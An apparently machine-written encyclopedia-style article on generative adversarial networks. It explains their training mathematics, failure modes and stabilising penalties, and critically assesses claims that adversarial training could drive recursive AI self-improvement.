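# Generative adversarial networks and the claim that they could drive self-improving AI

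## What a GAN is and what has been claimed for it

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images of faces. The discriminator receives a mix of real examples and the generator's samples and estimates which are real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Since about 2017, journalists, forum users and researchers have suggested that this kind of competition could let AI systems improve themselves quickly and with little human input.

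### Neural networks and generative models

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes numbers as input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic to produce other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each parameter changes. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats both steps with new examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

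A generative model produces new examples that resemble a given collection, whereas the cat detector only sorts the examples it receives. The generative model is trained to match the data distribution, the probabilities with which the real examples occur. If one photograph in ten shows a person with glasses, about one generated face in ten should have them too. Choosing a loss is difficult because a good new face matches no photograph in the collection, so comparing it pixel by pixel with a particular photograph is a poor measure of its quality.

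Goodfellow's solution was to have a second network learn the loss. According to MIT Technology Review, he had the idea over a beer, after telling friends that their plan, a complex statistical analysis of the elements of photographs, would take far too much computing. He wrote the code that night, and it worked the first time.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side's progress forces the other to improve, until nobody can tell the false notes from genuine ones. The analogy leaves out that the generator has no direct access to the real data. It turns random numbers into samples and learns only from the discriminator's verdicts. These provide much more information than an arrest would, because backpropagation through the discriminator computes how each pixel would have to change for a sample to look more genuine.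 In theory, the contest ends when the generator's samples have the same probability distribution as the real data and the discriminator can do no better than assign every sample a probability of one half of being real.

The first experiments used small images of handwritten digits, faces and everyday objects, and Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that their samples were at least competitive with those of the better generative models of the time. GANs later became the leading image generators. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, overtook them around the time Dhariwal and Nichol published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). Engineers now often use discriminators as components of other systems, above all to help compress a slow diffusion model into one that needs only a few steps, as Mao, Wang and colleagues describe in *Understanding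 Diffusion Acceleration* (2026).

### The claim in its proponents' words

HuffPost's *When Robots Compete*, a 2017 contributor article, took the idea well beyond pictures. It called competition between AI agents a "dramatic accelerator of advancement in artificial intelligence" that lets them learn "an order of magnitude faster than they could learn on their own". It tied this to the singularity that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted, the point "when computers begin to propagate computers". WIRED expressed a similar idea that year in the headline *Google’s Dueling Neural Networks Spar to Get Smarter, No Humans Required*.

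The HuffPost article's only evidence is the realistic images that GANs produce and some work at Facebook on predicting the next frame of a video. It gives no measurement comparing two competing networks with one network learning alone, so its order-of-magnitude claim is unsupported. The article also says GANs learn "without human supervision", which is true only in the sense that nobody has to label the images. A GAN still has to be trained on photographs that people took.

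The other early statement is a question on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many users write about AI risk. On 17 October 2020 the user stick109 asked whether anyone had tried to combine a GAN with GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released that year. (A language model is a network that learns to predict how a text continues.) A second network would ask GPT-3 questions and judge whether its answers were correct, giving GPT-3 an "opportunity to improve". LessWrong's *GAN* page lists the question with 4 points and 3 comments.

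The proposal from stick109 is not really a GAN, because it has only questions and marks, with no real examples for a discriminator to compare with the model's output. One commenter suggested a network to distinguish GPT-3's text from human text, which would bring the proposal closer to the original GAN scheme. The commenter doubted that this would add much, because GPT-3 already learns to continue text as a human would.

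Both sources are informal, so they count as statements of the idea rather than evidence for it. According to HuffPost's notice on the article, contributors controlled their own work and posted freely, and the LessWrong poster wondered whether the question made sense. Researchers have since made comparably large claims for related methods. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as a step towards language models that achieve "superhuman reasoning capabilities" on their own, and *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls self-evolving language models "a scalable path toward superintelligence". Neither method is a GAN, though both use one learner to test another.

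### Three things the claim can mean

The vocabulary of self-improvement is part of the problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, lists eight terms such as "self-play", "self-reward" and "self-train", and argues that each names a mechanism while the ambitions behind them differ fundamentally. Claims about GANs are loose in the same way and can be read in at least three ways.

In the most modest sense, self-improvement means that a model gets better during one training run, which GANs plainly do. The generator and discriminator together even fit a loose definition of self-improvement, in which a system becomes more capable through training signals that it largely produces itself, because much of the generator's training signal comes from the discriminator. But almost every successful training run in machine learning makes a model better, so improvement during one run is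 no reason to expect anything dramatic.

A more interesting possibility is that the model surpasses its data. The board game Go shows clearly what this means. According to Scientific American, AlphaGo analysed millions of moves by human experts, played a great many games against itself, and went on to beat the top human player. Winning does not depend on resembling expert play, so a program can do better than the experts it learned from. Computer programs and mathematical proofs can also be scored without comparing them to human examples. Photographs mostly lack such a score, because it is hard to say what a face more real than the real ones would be, and a generator that reproduces the data distribution perfectly has, by definition, not surpassed it.

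The singularity requires self-improvement to be recursive, meaning that each improvement also makes the system better at producing the next one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this as AI speeding up its own research and development, which yields better AI systems that speed it up further. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers something closer to a test. A system shows "recursive gain" if it helps to build a successor that needs less effort for an improvement of similar size, or gets a larger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. In 2015 Yampolskiy made a related distinction, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Weak recursive self-improvement optimises performance within a fixed algorithm and runs into diminishing returns, whereas the strong form improves the capacity to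 improve. An ordinary GAN is at best an example of the weak form, because its two networks change but the rule by which they learn stays as the engineers wrote it.

*From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work, for instance because more contributors work in parallel. So even if the HuffPost contributor had shown a tenfold gain in learning speed, it would not have been evidence of recursion. The contributor goes from images that improve within a run to computers that build better computers, without arguing for the steps in between.

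Researchers blur the same boundary. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has a single language model write instructions for itself and then learn to follow them. The ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement lists this work in its *Accepted Papers* (2026), although the training algorithm never changes. The work arguably belongs there because the model is also supposed to get better at writing the instructions it learns from. Only a measurement could settle whether later improvements then take fewer resources.

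### GANs, self-play and challenger–solver training

Arguments about GANs often rely on evidence from two related training methods. In self-play, a system plays a game against copies or earlier versions of itself. In challenger–solver training, one model sets tasks and another learns to solve them, or a single model takes both roles. The answers may be scored by a verifier, which is a check that does not depend on the trained model's opinion, such as a program test. Where no verifier exists, a model called a judge may score them instead.

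| Scheme | What each player earns reward for | What comes from outside the loop | Where the game ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | Discriminator: telling real samples from generated ones. Generator: samples that pass as real | The real examples | When the generator's samples match the data distribution |
| Self-play | Both sides: winning | The rules of the game, which score every finished match | At perfect play |
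| Challenger–solver training | Challenger: tasks that the solver finds hard. Solver: answers that score well | A language model that has already learned from human text and, in most versions, a verifier or judge | No fixed point; progress stalls when the marks stop separating better answers from worse |

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the standard example of self-play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play with the rules but no human games. One network, guided by a search through possible continuations, chose the moves for both sides. Each game counted as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the network to predict these results and to favour the moves that the search had preferred. In chess, AlphaZero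 overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

AlphaZero is the best early evidence that a learner can far exceed human level without any human examples. It is weaker evidence for anything broader, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and AlphaZero did not change its own method of learning. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

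Challenger–solver training tries to apply the idea to language models, where no fixed rules determine the winner. The main design decision is therefore what should mark the answers. In Zhao and colleagues' system, one model both writes and solves small programming puzzles, and a Python interpreter runs the code to establish the right answer. The model gets no reward for writing a puzzle that it always solves or never solves. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a puzzle that it solves in 2 attempts out of 10 gets a reward of 0.8.

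Huang and colleagues don't use the interpreter. Their solver answers each mathematics question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, less a deduction for repetitive questions. Before that deduction, the reward is 1 when 5 in 10 answers agree and 0.4 when 2 in 10 do. Both formulas steer the challenger away from questions that are hopeless or trivial. The important difference is that when the solver makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote counts it as correct, whereas Python would mark it wrong.

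These schemes vary in how adversarial they are. In the simpler version of their method, Kuba and colleagues reward the challenger by exactly as much as the solver loses, which makes the two roles as opposed as the players in a GAN. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) call their game "adversarial but not strictly zero-sum", because the challenger must also keep its tasks varied and well formed. "Adversarial training", meaning training two learners with opposed goals, can describe all of these schemes, but some researchers distance their work from the term. Kuba and colleagues describe training against a separate adversary as "notoriously unstable" and give that as one reason for letting a single model play both roles.

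A GAN therefore differs from other such contests in its target. Real examples fix that target, and a generator that reaches equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing alone, has nothing left to learn from the game. A chess player who has matched every human master, by contrast, can still learn by losing to a stronger opponent. Language models trained with a judge fall somewhere between the two. Chu and colleagues argue that a judge that never changes limits how far the solver can improve, because training yields no further signal once the solver has exhausted the differences in quality that the judge can detect. They propose training the judge as well.

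People who agree on how these schemes work still hold three main views about the claim. The open-ended view is that competition itself drives improvement without a fixed limit, because each player's progress gives the other a harder problem. The data-bound view is that adversarial training can't take a model beyond its data, because a discriminator rewards only resemblance to real examples. The outside-check view is that models can improve beyond their data, but only while something independent of them, such as a proof checker or the rules of a game, determines what counts as better.

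## How GAN training works

The three views disagree about how much a generator can learn from its discriminator. In an idealised GAN, the discriminator computes exactly how much more common each kind of sample is in the data than in the generator's output, and the generator uses that information to remove the difference. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that such a GAN ends up reproducing the data distribution. Real GANs break every assumption of the proof to some degree, so the proof is more useful for understanding the goal of training than for predicting how any one run will go.

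### One round of training

Let *z* stand for a list of random numbers, which engineers call noise, and *x* for an example such as an image. The generator turns *z* into a sample G(z). The discriminator turns *x* into D(x), its estimate of the probability that *x* is real. A training run repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of noise from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and pass it through the generator to get a batch of generated samples.
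2. Draw a batch of the same size from the real examples.
3. Pass both batches through the discriminator, and move its parameters one small step in the direction that raises D for the real examples and lowers it for the generated ones.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the discriminator has taken *k* steps.
5. Draw fresh noise, generate another batch, and move the generator's parameters one small step in the direction that raises D for these samples. The discriminator's parameters stay fixed.

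Step 5 uses no real examples. The gradient passes from the discriminator back through the generated images to the generator's parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a possible advantage in this, because the generator cannot copy pieces of the training images directly into its parameters.

In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, a machine-learning conference lecture, Goodfellow (2016) compares training the generator to a strange kind of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, the generator receives the gradient of its score as well as the score, and the scoring rule keeps changing because the discriminator learns too.

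In theory, the discriminator should finish learning before each step of the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this because it would take far too much computation. It would also lead to overfitting, in which a network memorises the examples in a limited dataset. They set *k*, the number of discriminator steps per generator step, to 1, which required the least computation, and relied on the generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to stay near its best. Two years later, Goodfellow reported that larger values of *k* did not usually bring a clear improvement.

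### The value function

A single formula, the value function, describes what both networks are trying to achieve in the original version of the game:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, taken over real examples *x* from the data distribution in the first term and over noise *z* in the second. The logarithms are natural.

The first term rewards the discriminator for recognising real examples. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. A real image that receives D = 0.9 therefore contributes −0.11, while one that receives 0.01 contributes −4.61, so a confident mistake is penalised far more than a hesitant one. The second term does the same for generated samples, using 1 − D, the probability the discriminator assigns to a sample being generated.

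Suppose the discriminator gives two real images scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two generated images scores of 0.3 and 0.2. The first term is −0.31 and the second is −0.29, so V is about −0.60. A perfect discriminator would bring V to 0, and one that scored every image 0.5 would bring it to −1.39. The discriminator's step raises V, and the generator's step can lower it only through the second term, because the generator doesn't affect the real images.

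Goodfellow and colleagues write the game as min over G, max over D, of V(D, G). For any given generator G, the discriminator D should maximize V, and the generator should minimize that maximum. The game is zero-sum, since whatever one side gains the other loses.

### The ideal discriminator

To find the best discriminator, hold the generator fixed. Write p_data(x) for the probability of *x* under the data distribution and p_g(x) for the probability that the generator produces it. (For images these are densities, meaning probabilities per unit of volume, but the argument is the same.) A particular *x* contributes this much to V:

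p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_g(x) · log(1 − D(x))

If D can take any value at each *x*, regardless of its value elsewhere, then the best discriminator maximises this expression separately for every *x*. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to D(x) is zero:

p_data(x) / D(x) − p_g(x) / (1 − D(x)) = 0

Solving for D(x) gives the ideal discriminator, D∗:

D∗(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

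The discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated images. If a certain kind of image is three times as common among the real ones as among the generated ones, three in four images of that kind are real, and the formula gives D∗ = 0.75.

The odds that *x* is real are D∗ divided by 1 − D∗. The shared denominator cancels, which leaves p_data(x) / p_g(x). This is the density ratio: how much more likely a sample is under the data than under the generator. Taking logarithms,

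log-odds of D∗(x) = log p_data(x) − log p_g(x)

So an ideal discriminator computes the density ratio, even though it is trained only to sort images into two classes. This is useful because nobody can write down p_data for photographs, and an ordinary GAN generator produces samples but not their probabilities. Goodfellow calls estimating this ratio the key technique that distinguishes GANs from two older families of generative model, but notes that the estimate can suffer from the usual problems of classifiers, such as overfitting. He also suggests that the discriminator is more like a teacher than an adversary, since the generator learns from its estimate.

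The ratio is defined only where the data or the generator produces samples. Elsewhere it is zero divided by zero, and training does not determine the discriminator's output.

### What the generator minimises

Against an ideal discriminator, the generator's cost is the value of V with D∗ put in place of D:

C(G) = E over real x of log[p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))] + E over generated x of log[p_g(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))]

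Let q(x) be the average of the two distributions, (p_data(x) + p_g(x)) / 2. Both denominators equal 2q(x). Taking the factor of one half out of each logarithm gives −log 2 twice, or −log 4 in total. What remains is a pair of Kullback–Leibler divergences. The divergence KL(a‖b) is the average, over samples from distribution *a*, of log[a(x) / b(x)]. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The cost becomes

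C(G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data‖q) + KL(p_g‖q) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the mean of the two Kullback–Leibler terms. It always lies between 0 and log 2, or about 0.69 (Huang and Zhang, 2022, *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*). It is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the cost has a single minimum, at p_g = p_data. There the cost is −log 4, about −1.39, and D∗ is one half everywhere.

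Suppose, for example, that 80% of the faces in the data have no glasses and 20% have them, while the generator produces 20% without and 80% with. For a face without glasses, D∗ is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. For a face with glasses, it is 0.2. The real faces contribute 0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2, about −0.50, to the cost. The generated faces also contribute about −0.50, so the cost is about −1.00. This is 0.39 above the minimum, and half of this gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, about 0.19 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

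| Generator's share without / with glasses | D∗ without / with glasses | Cost | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.80 / 0.20 | −1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.62 / 0.29 | −1.28 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.50 / 0.50 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.44 / 1 | −1.24 | 0.07 |

While faces without glasses make up less than 80% of the generator's output, D∗ for them is above one half, and the generator lowers its loss by producing more of them. Once their share passes 80%, D∗ drops below one half, and the generator lowers its loss by producing fewer. But the penalty for leaving out a rare kind of face altogether is small. A generator that never produces faces with glasses has a divergence of only 0.07.

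### The loss used in practice

The original loss works badly at the start of training. Early samples look nothing like the data, so the discriminator rejects them with high confidence, and log(1 − D(G(z))) is then almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed that the generator minimise −log D(G(z)) instead. This maximises the probability that the discriminator is wrong, rather than minimising the probability that it is right.

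The two losses have different gradients. Most discriminators compute log-odds first and then convert them to a probability, D. As the log-odds rise, the original loss falls at a rate of D and the alternative loss at a rate of 1 − D. When the discriminator gives a fake a probability of 0.01, the gradient has size 0.01 under the original loss and 0.99 under the alternative. The two are equal at D = 0.5. The original loss therefore gives the weakest signal for the worst samples, which most need to change.

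The effect can be large. Suppose the real and generated data are numbers drawn from bell curves centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal log-odds are then 50 − 10*x*, so D∗ is about 2 × 10⁻²² at *x* = 10. The original loss has a gradient of about 2 × 10⁻²¹ there, too small to be useful, while the alternative loss has a gradient of 10.

This alternative loss is the usual choice. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues, including Goodfellow, report in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) that the experiments published in 2014 already used it, as did several influential later implementations. The founding paper's theorem therefore applies to a slightly different game from the one that produced its pictures. With the alternative loss, the game is no longer zero-sum, and no single value function describes it.

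What the alternative loss minimises was unclear until Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked it out. Against an ideal discriminator, the generator follows the gradient of

KL(p_g‖p_data) − 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

The minus sign looked like a fault to them because that term alone pushes the two distributions apart. But the whole expression simplifies to 2 · KL(q‖p_data), which is zero only when the distributions match, so the target stays the same.

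The alternative loss does change which errors are penalised most before the generator reaches the minimum. Arjovsky and Bottou observe that KL(p_g‖p_data) penalises implausible samples heavily and missing kinds of sample very little. The glasses example shows the same pattern. Under the original loss, the generator that draws glasses on half its faces does better than the one that never draws them (0.10 above the minimum, against 0.15). Under the alternative loss, the one that never draws them does better (0.07, against 0.12). This fits GANs' reputation for sharp images with little variety, though Goodfellow doubted that the choice of divergence was the main cause. GANs designed to minimise the opposite divergence, KL(p_data‖p_g), also tended to produce only a few kinds of sample.

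A better loss also cannot supply information that the discriminator lacks. The generator's gradient multiplies how the loss changes with the discriminator's output by how that output changes with the sample. The alternative loss strengthens only the first factor. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) describes a problem that remains when real and generated samples do not overlap. An ideal discriminator's output then changes steeply somewhere between the two groups and is nearly flat around the generated samples, so it gives the generator little information about how to change them.

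### What the convergence proof assumes

The theorem about the minimum identifies the best generator but does not show that training finds it. Goodfellow and colleagues give a separate proof that it does. The proof assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity, so they can represent any function; that the discriminator reaches its ideal form before every generator step; and that each generator step changes the distribution p_g directly, in a way that lowers the loss. As a function of p_g, the loss is shaped like a bowl with its one lowest point at p_data, so small enough steps downhill must lead there.

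The assumption of unlimited capacity fails because real networks are finite. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that this can undermine the formulas themselves. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. A generator that starts from, say, 100 random numbers can reach only a thin surface within the space of all such images, however large the network is. Real photographs probably lie close to another thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide. When they don't, a perfect discriminator exists and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum of log 2, no matter how close the surfaces are.

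The assumption of an ideal discriminator fails by design, because *k* is small. It also fails because a training set contains only finitely many examples. According to *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017), a fully trained discriminator will inevitably separate those examples perfectly from the generated samples. It then no longer estimates the true density ratio.

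Arjovsky and Bottou tested how a nearly ideal discriminator affects training. They trained GANs for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze each generator, and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images were very good. With the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank quickly as the new discriminator learned, falling by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps in the most extreme case.

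So GANs seem to work partly because the discriminator falls short of the ideal. Goodfellow's tutorial had argued the opposite: only an ideal discriminator estimates the ratio correctly, so it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator, and a vanishing gradient should be fixed with a better loss. Fedus and colleagues' experiments on simple artificial data partly support him. With the alternative loss, taking five discriminator steps for each generator step did not make the gradient vanish, but taking 100 gave worse results than taking 1, 5 or 10.

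Direct updates of the distribution are the furthest from practice, because engineers can change only the generator's parameters, and each parameter affects many samples at once. Making faces with glasses more common may also alter the hair or the background. The loss is bowl-shaped as a function of the generator's distribution, p_g, but may not be as a function of its parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the parameter space has multiple critical points, where the gradient is zero, but defended the method by citing how well neural networks perform in practice. In 2016 Goodfellow wrote that no theoretical argument showed whether GANs with real networks should converge. GANs often fail to converge in practice.

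Huang and Zhang identify one place where the algorithm differs from the theory. They proved that if the samples could move freely, each following the slope of an ideal discriminator, their distribution would converge to p_data. They then showed that the generator's step under the original loss is equivalent to computing a slightly better position for every sample, then adjusting the parameters to reduce the squared distance between each sample and its own new position. This adjustment is stricter than necessary, because only the samples as a group have to match the new positions. If it stops partway, the samples' distribution can end up no closer to the data.

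Huang and Zhang illustrate this with six points on a line, so it is a plausible but unmeasured cause of failure. They leave a remedy to future work. Their convergence proof also requires the data density to be above zero everywhere, which would not be true of images confined to a thin surface.

### The Wasserstein variant

If the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives no useful slope, the generator can minimise a different distance. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) uses the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it travels. The paper gives the example of two parallel lines, one holding the real data and the other the generated samples. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is log 2 at any gap and drops to 0 only when the lines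 coincide. The Wasserstein distance equals the gap, so it shrinks steadily as the generator improves. To estimate this distance, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a critic, a network that can output any number instead of a probability. The critic is trained to maximise its average output on real examples minus its average output on generated ones, and the generator is trained to minimise this difference. The critic's output must not change too fast as its input changes, because otherwise the difference could grow without limit. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced this by clipping every parameter to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. They trained the critic for five steps per generator step. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced the clipping with a gradient penalty, a term added to the critic's loss that keeps its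 output from changing too steeply.

On pictures of bedrooms, the critic's estimate of the distance fell as the images improved. In an ordinary GAN, the estimated Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed level or rose even as the images improved, which is evidence against the idea that training works by reducing it.

Later work cast doubt on the explanation. Fedus and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN with the alternative loss on a version of the parallel-lines problem, and the GAN succeeded, though its fit could worsen in higher dimensions. They also found that gradient penalties helped GANs that did not use the Wasserstein distance.

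In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) found that the critic's loss is a poor approximation of the true Wasserstein distance, and that methods which estimate the distance between batches more accurately produce worse images. The distance compares images pixel by pixel, so it favours blurry averages. In their tests, batches of real images from the dataset, standing in for a perfect generator's output, scored worse than a set of averaged cluster centres. They attribute the success of Wasserstein GANs to the limit on the critic's slope and a fortunate choice of settings. They argue that researchers need to look beyond finding the right distance and understand what happens when two networks take turns changing each other's task.

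## Why GAN training is unstable and what steadies it

Two networks that keep changing each other's task can fail in three ways. The generator's gradient can vanish, which stops it from learning. The networks can circle the equilibrium without settling. The generator can also produce only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data, a failure called mode collapse. Circling and mode collapse matter most for the claim about self-improvement, because each network can keep getting better at beating its current opponent while the samples get no closer to the data. The most reliable remedies restrain the discriminator or change what it compares.

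These failures are hard to recognise from the loss. When an ordinary network trains, a falling loss means progress. A GAN generator's loss depends on the discriminator, which is also changing, so it can rise while the images improve. In their survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, Padala and Gujar (2018) note that the loss can even diverge while the network produces realistic images. Engineers therefore have to check the samples, or measurements made on them.

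### When the gradient vanishes

The signs of a vanishing gradient are a discriminator with nearly perfect accuracy and a generator whose samples hardly change. Arjovsky and Bottou showed in experiments that the gradient collapses under the original loss, and they also proved an upper limit on its size. Suppose a perfect discriminator exists, and the trained one differs from it by less than ε in output and slope combined. The generator's gradient is then smaller than M · ε / (1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the samples respond to the generator's parameters. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this limit from about 0.11M to about 0.01M.

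The alternative loss, −log D, avoids the vanishing gradient but can make the updates erratic. Its gradient contains the discriminator's slope divided by its output. When the discriminator is nearly perfect, both numbers are close to zero for generated samples and consist mostly of error, so their ratio can take almost any value. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if these errors are independent random noise, the generator's updates have infinite variance and no preferred direction. They conceded that independence was too strong an assumption, but in their experiments the gradient did grow sharply and become noisier as the discriminator approached its optimum, except in a GAN that had already converged. The resulting updates made the images worse.

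One remedy is instance noise, random noise added to both the real and the generated samples before the discriminator sees them. The noise thickens the thin surfaces on which the two sets of samples lie until the surfaces overlap. No discriminator can then separate the sets perfectly, so the generator receives a usable slope. Engineers can reduce the noise as training goes on. Instance noise also stops the two networks from circling, for reasons that are easier to see in a much smaller GAN.

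### The Dirac-GAN: why the players circle

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied a GAN with only one parameter per player. All the real data lie at the point 0 on a line. The generator always outputs the same number, θ. The discriminator computes ψx, the log-odds that a number *x* is real, so ψ is the slope of its output. Mathematicians call a distribution with all its probability at one point a Dirac distribution, hence the name Dirac-GAN. Its only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat. (Mescheder and colleagues give ψ the opposite sign, which only reverses the direction of rotation.)

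The real example always gets log-odds of ψ · 0 = 0, a probability of one half, whatever the discriminator does. Its term in the value function is therefore constant, which leaves

V = −log 2 − log(1 + e^(ψθ))

The discriminator raises V and the generator lowers it. Let *s* be the probability of being real that the discriminator gives to the generated number. Differentiating V gives the direction in which each player moves:

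rate of change of θ = sψ

rate of change of ψ = −sθ

Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 and the discriminator starts flat. The generated number is to the right of the real data, so the discriminator develops a negative slope, which makes smaller numbers look more real. The generator moves left. The slope keeps getting steeper as long as θ is positive, so it is steepest when the generator reaches 0. The generator therefore overshoots, and the process is mirrored on the other side.

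The path is exactly a circle when the steps are infinitely small. The squared distance from the equilibrium is θ² + ψ², and its rate of change is 2θ · sψ − 2ψ · sθ, which is zero, so the players never get closer to the equilibrium.

Real training takes steps of a finite size, *h*. If both players update at the same time, the new values are θ + hsψ and ψ − hsθ. Squaring and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

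new squared distance = (1 + h²s²) · old squared distance

So the distance grows at every step, whatever the step size, because each step follows a tangent to the circle and ends outside it. Near the equilibrium *s* is about 1/2, the slope of the logistic loss there. With *h* = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.0025, about 1.00125, per step. One circuit takes about 126 steps, and after 1,000 steps the players are about 3.5 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start. Smaller steps only slow the spiral: with *h* = 0.01, 10,000 steps complete the same number of circuits, and the distance still grows by about 13%.

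In Goodfellow and colleagues' procedure, the players take turns, so each responds to the other's latest move. In the Dirac-GAN, this removes the outward drift unless the steps are very large, but Mescheder and colleagues found that the players then cycled stably with no sign of converging. The alternative loss helps a little, since it converges to the equilibrium when steps are infinitely small, but getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as long. It does not converge with simultaneous steps of any fixed size.

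At every point on the circle, each player moves in the direction that improves its score against the current opponent, but after a full circuit neither has gained anything. This happens because nothing pushes the discriminator back to being flat. When the generator is exactly on target, at θ = 0, the value V is the same for every ψ. A steep discriminator therefore scores as well as a flat one, even though its slope drives the generator away from the target.

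Mescheder and colleagues argue that this small example is relevant to images, because images probably lie near a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A discriminator can slope steeply in directions that lead off the surface without lowering its score, just as it can at θ = 0. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that GANs converge near the equilibrium if the data fill the space, so the argument depends on the data being thin. Data that are only nearly thin still make training difficult, because the pull towards the equilibrium is then very weak.

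### How a gradient penalty stops the circling

The obvious remedy is to make steepness costly. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, explains the aim: once the generator matches the data, its updates should be zero, and the easiest way to achieve this is a discriminator that is flat on the real data. In the Dirac-GAN the discriminator's slope is ψ everywhere, so the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², where γ sets its strength. This adds −γψ to the discriminator's movement. Near the equilibrium, with *s* = 1/2, the players follow

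rate of change of θ = ψ/2

rate of change of ψ = −θ/2 − γψ

To find out whether they settle, look for solutions in which both quantities change over time as e^(λt). The rate of change of each is then λ times its value. The first equation gives ψ = 2λθ. Putting this into the second and dividing by 2θ gives

λ² + γλ + 1/4 = 0

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

These two values of λ are the eigenvalues of the system. A negative real part means that the distance from the equilibrium shrinks, and an imaginary part means that the players rotate around it. Without a penalty the eigenvalues are ±i/2, so the players only rotate. Any positive γ makes both real parts negative, so the players approach the equilibrium. They spiral inwards when γ is below 1, and at γ = 1 the square root is zero and the rotation stops. The equations are the same as those for a weight on a spring, with γ as the friction.

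The table tracks the generator and discriminator as they take simultaneous steps of size 0.1. They start near the equilibrium, with the discriminator flat and the generator slightly off target. The table gives distances as multiples of the starting distance.

| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues | Movement | Distance after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Spirals outwards | 1.13 | 3.5 |
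| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | Spirals inwards | 0.41 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | −0.5 (twice) | Settles without circling | 0.05 | Practically 0 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | Settles without circling, but slowly | 0.78 | 0.08 |

With steps of this size, γ must exceed 0.025 to overcome the outward drift. Too strong a penalty, however, keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator hardly moves. Near the equilibrium, instance noise with variance σ² gives the same eigenvalues as a penalty of γ = σ²/2, so a variance of 2 is enough to stop the rotation.

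In a GAN for images, the slope becomes the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to all the pixels, and it varies from image to image. Engineers therefore have to choose where to penalise it. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions, both simplified from an earlier penalty by Roth and colleagues:

R1 = (γ/2) · average of the squared gradient over real examples

R2 = (γ/2) · average of the squared gradient over generated samples

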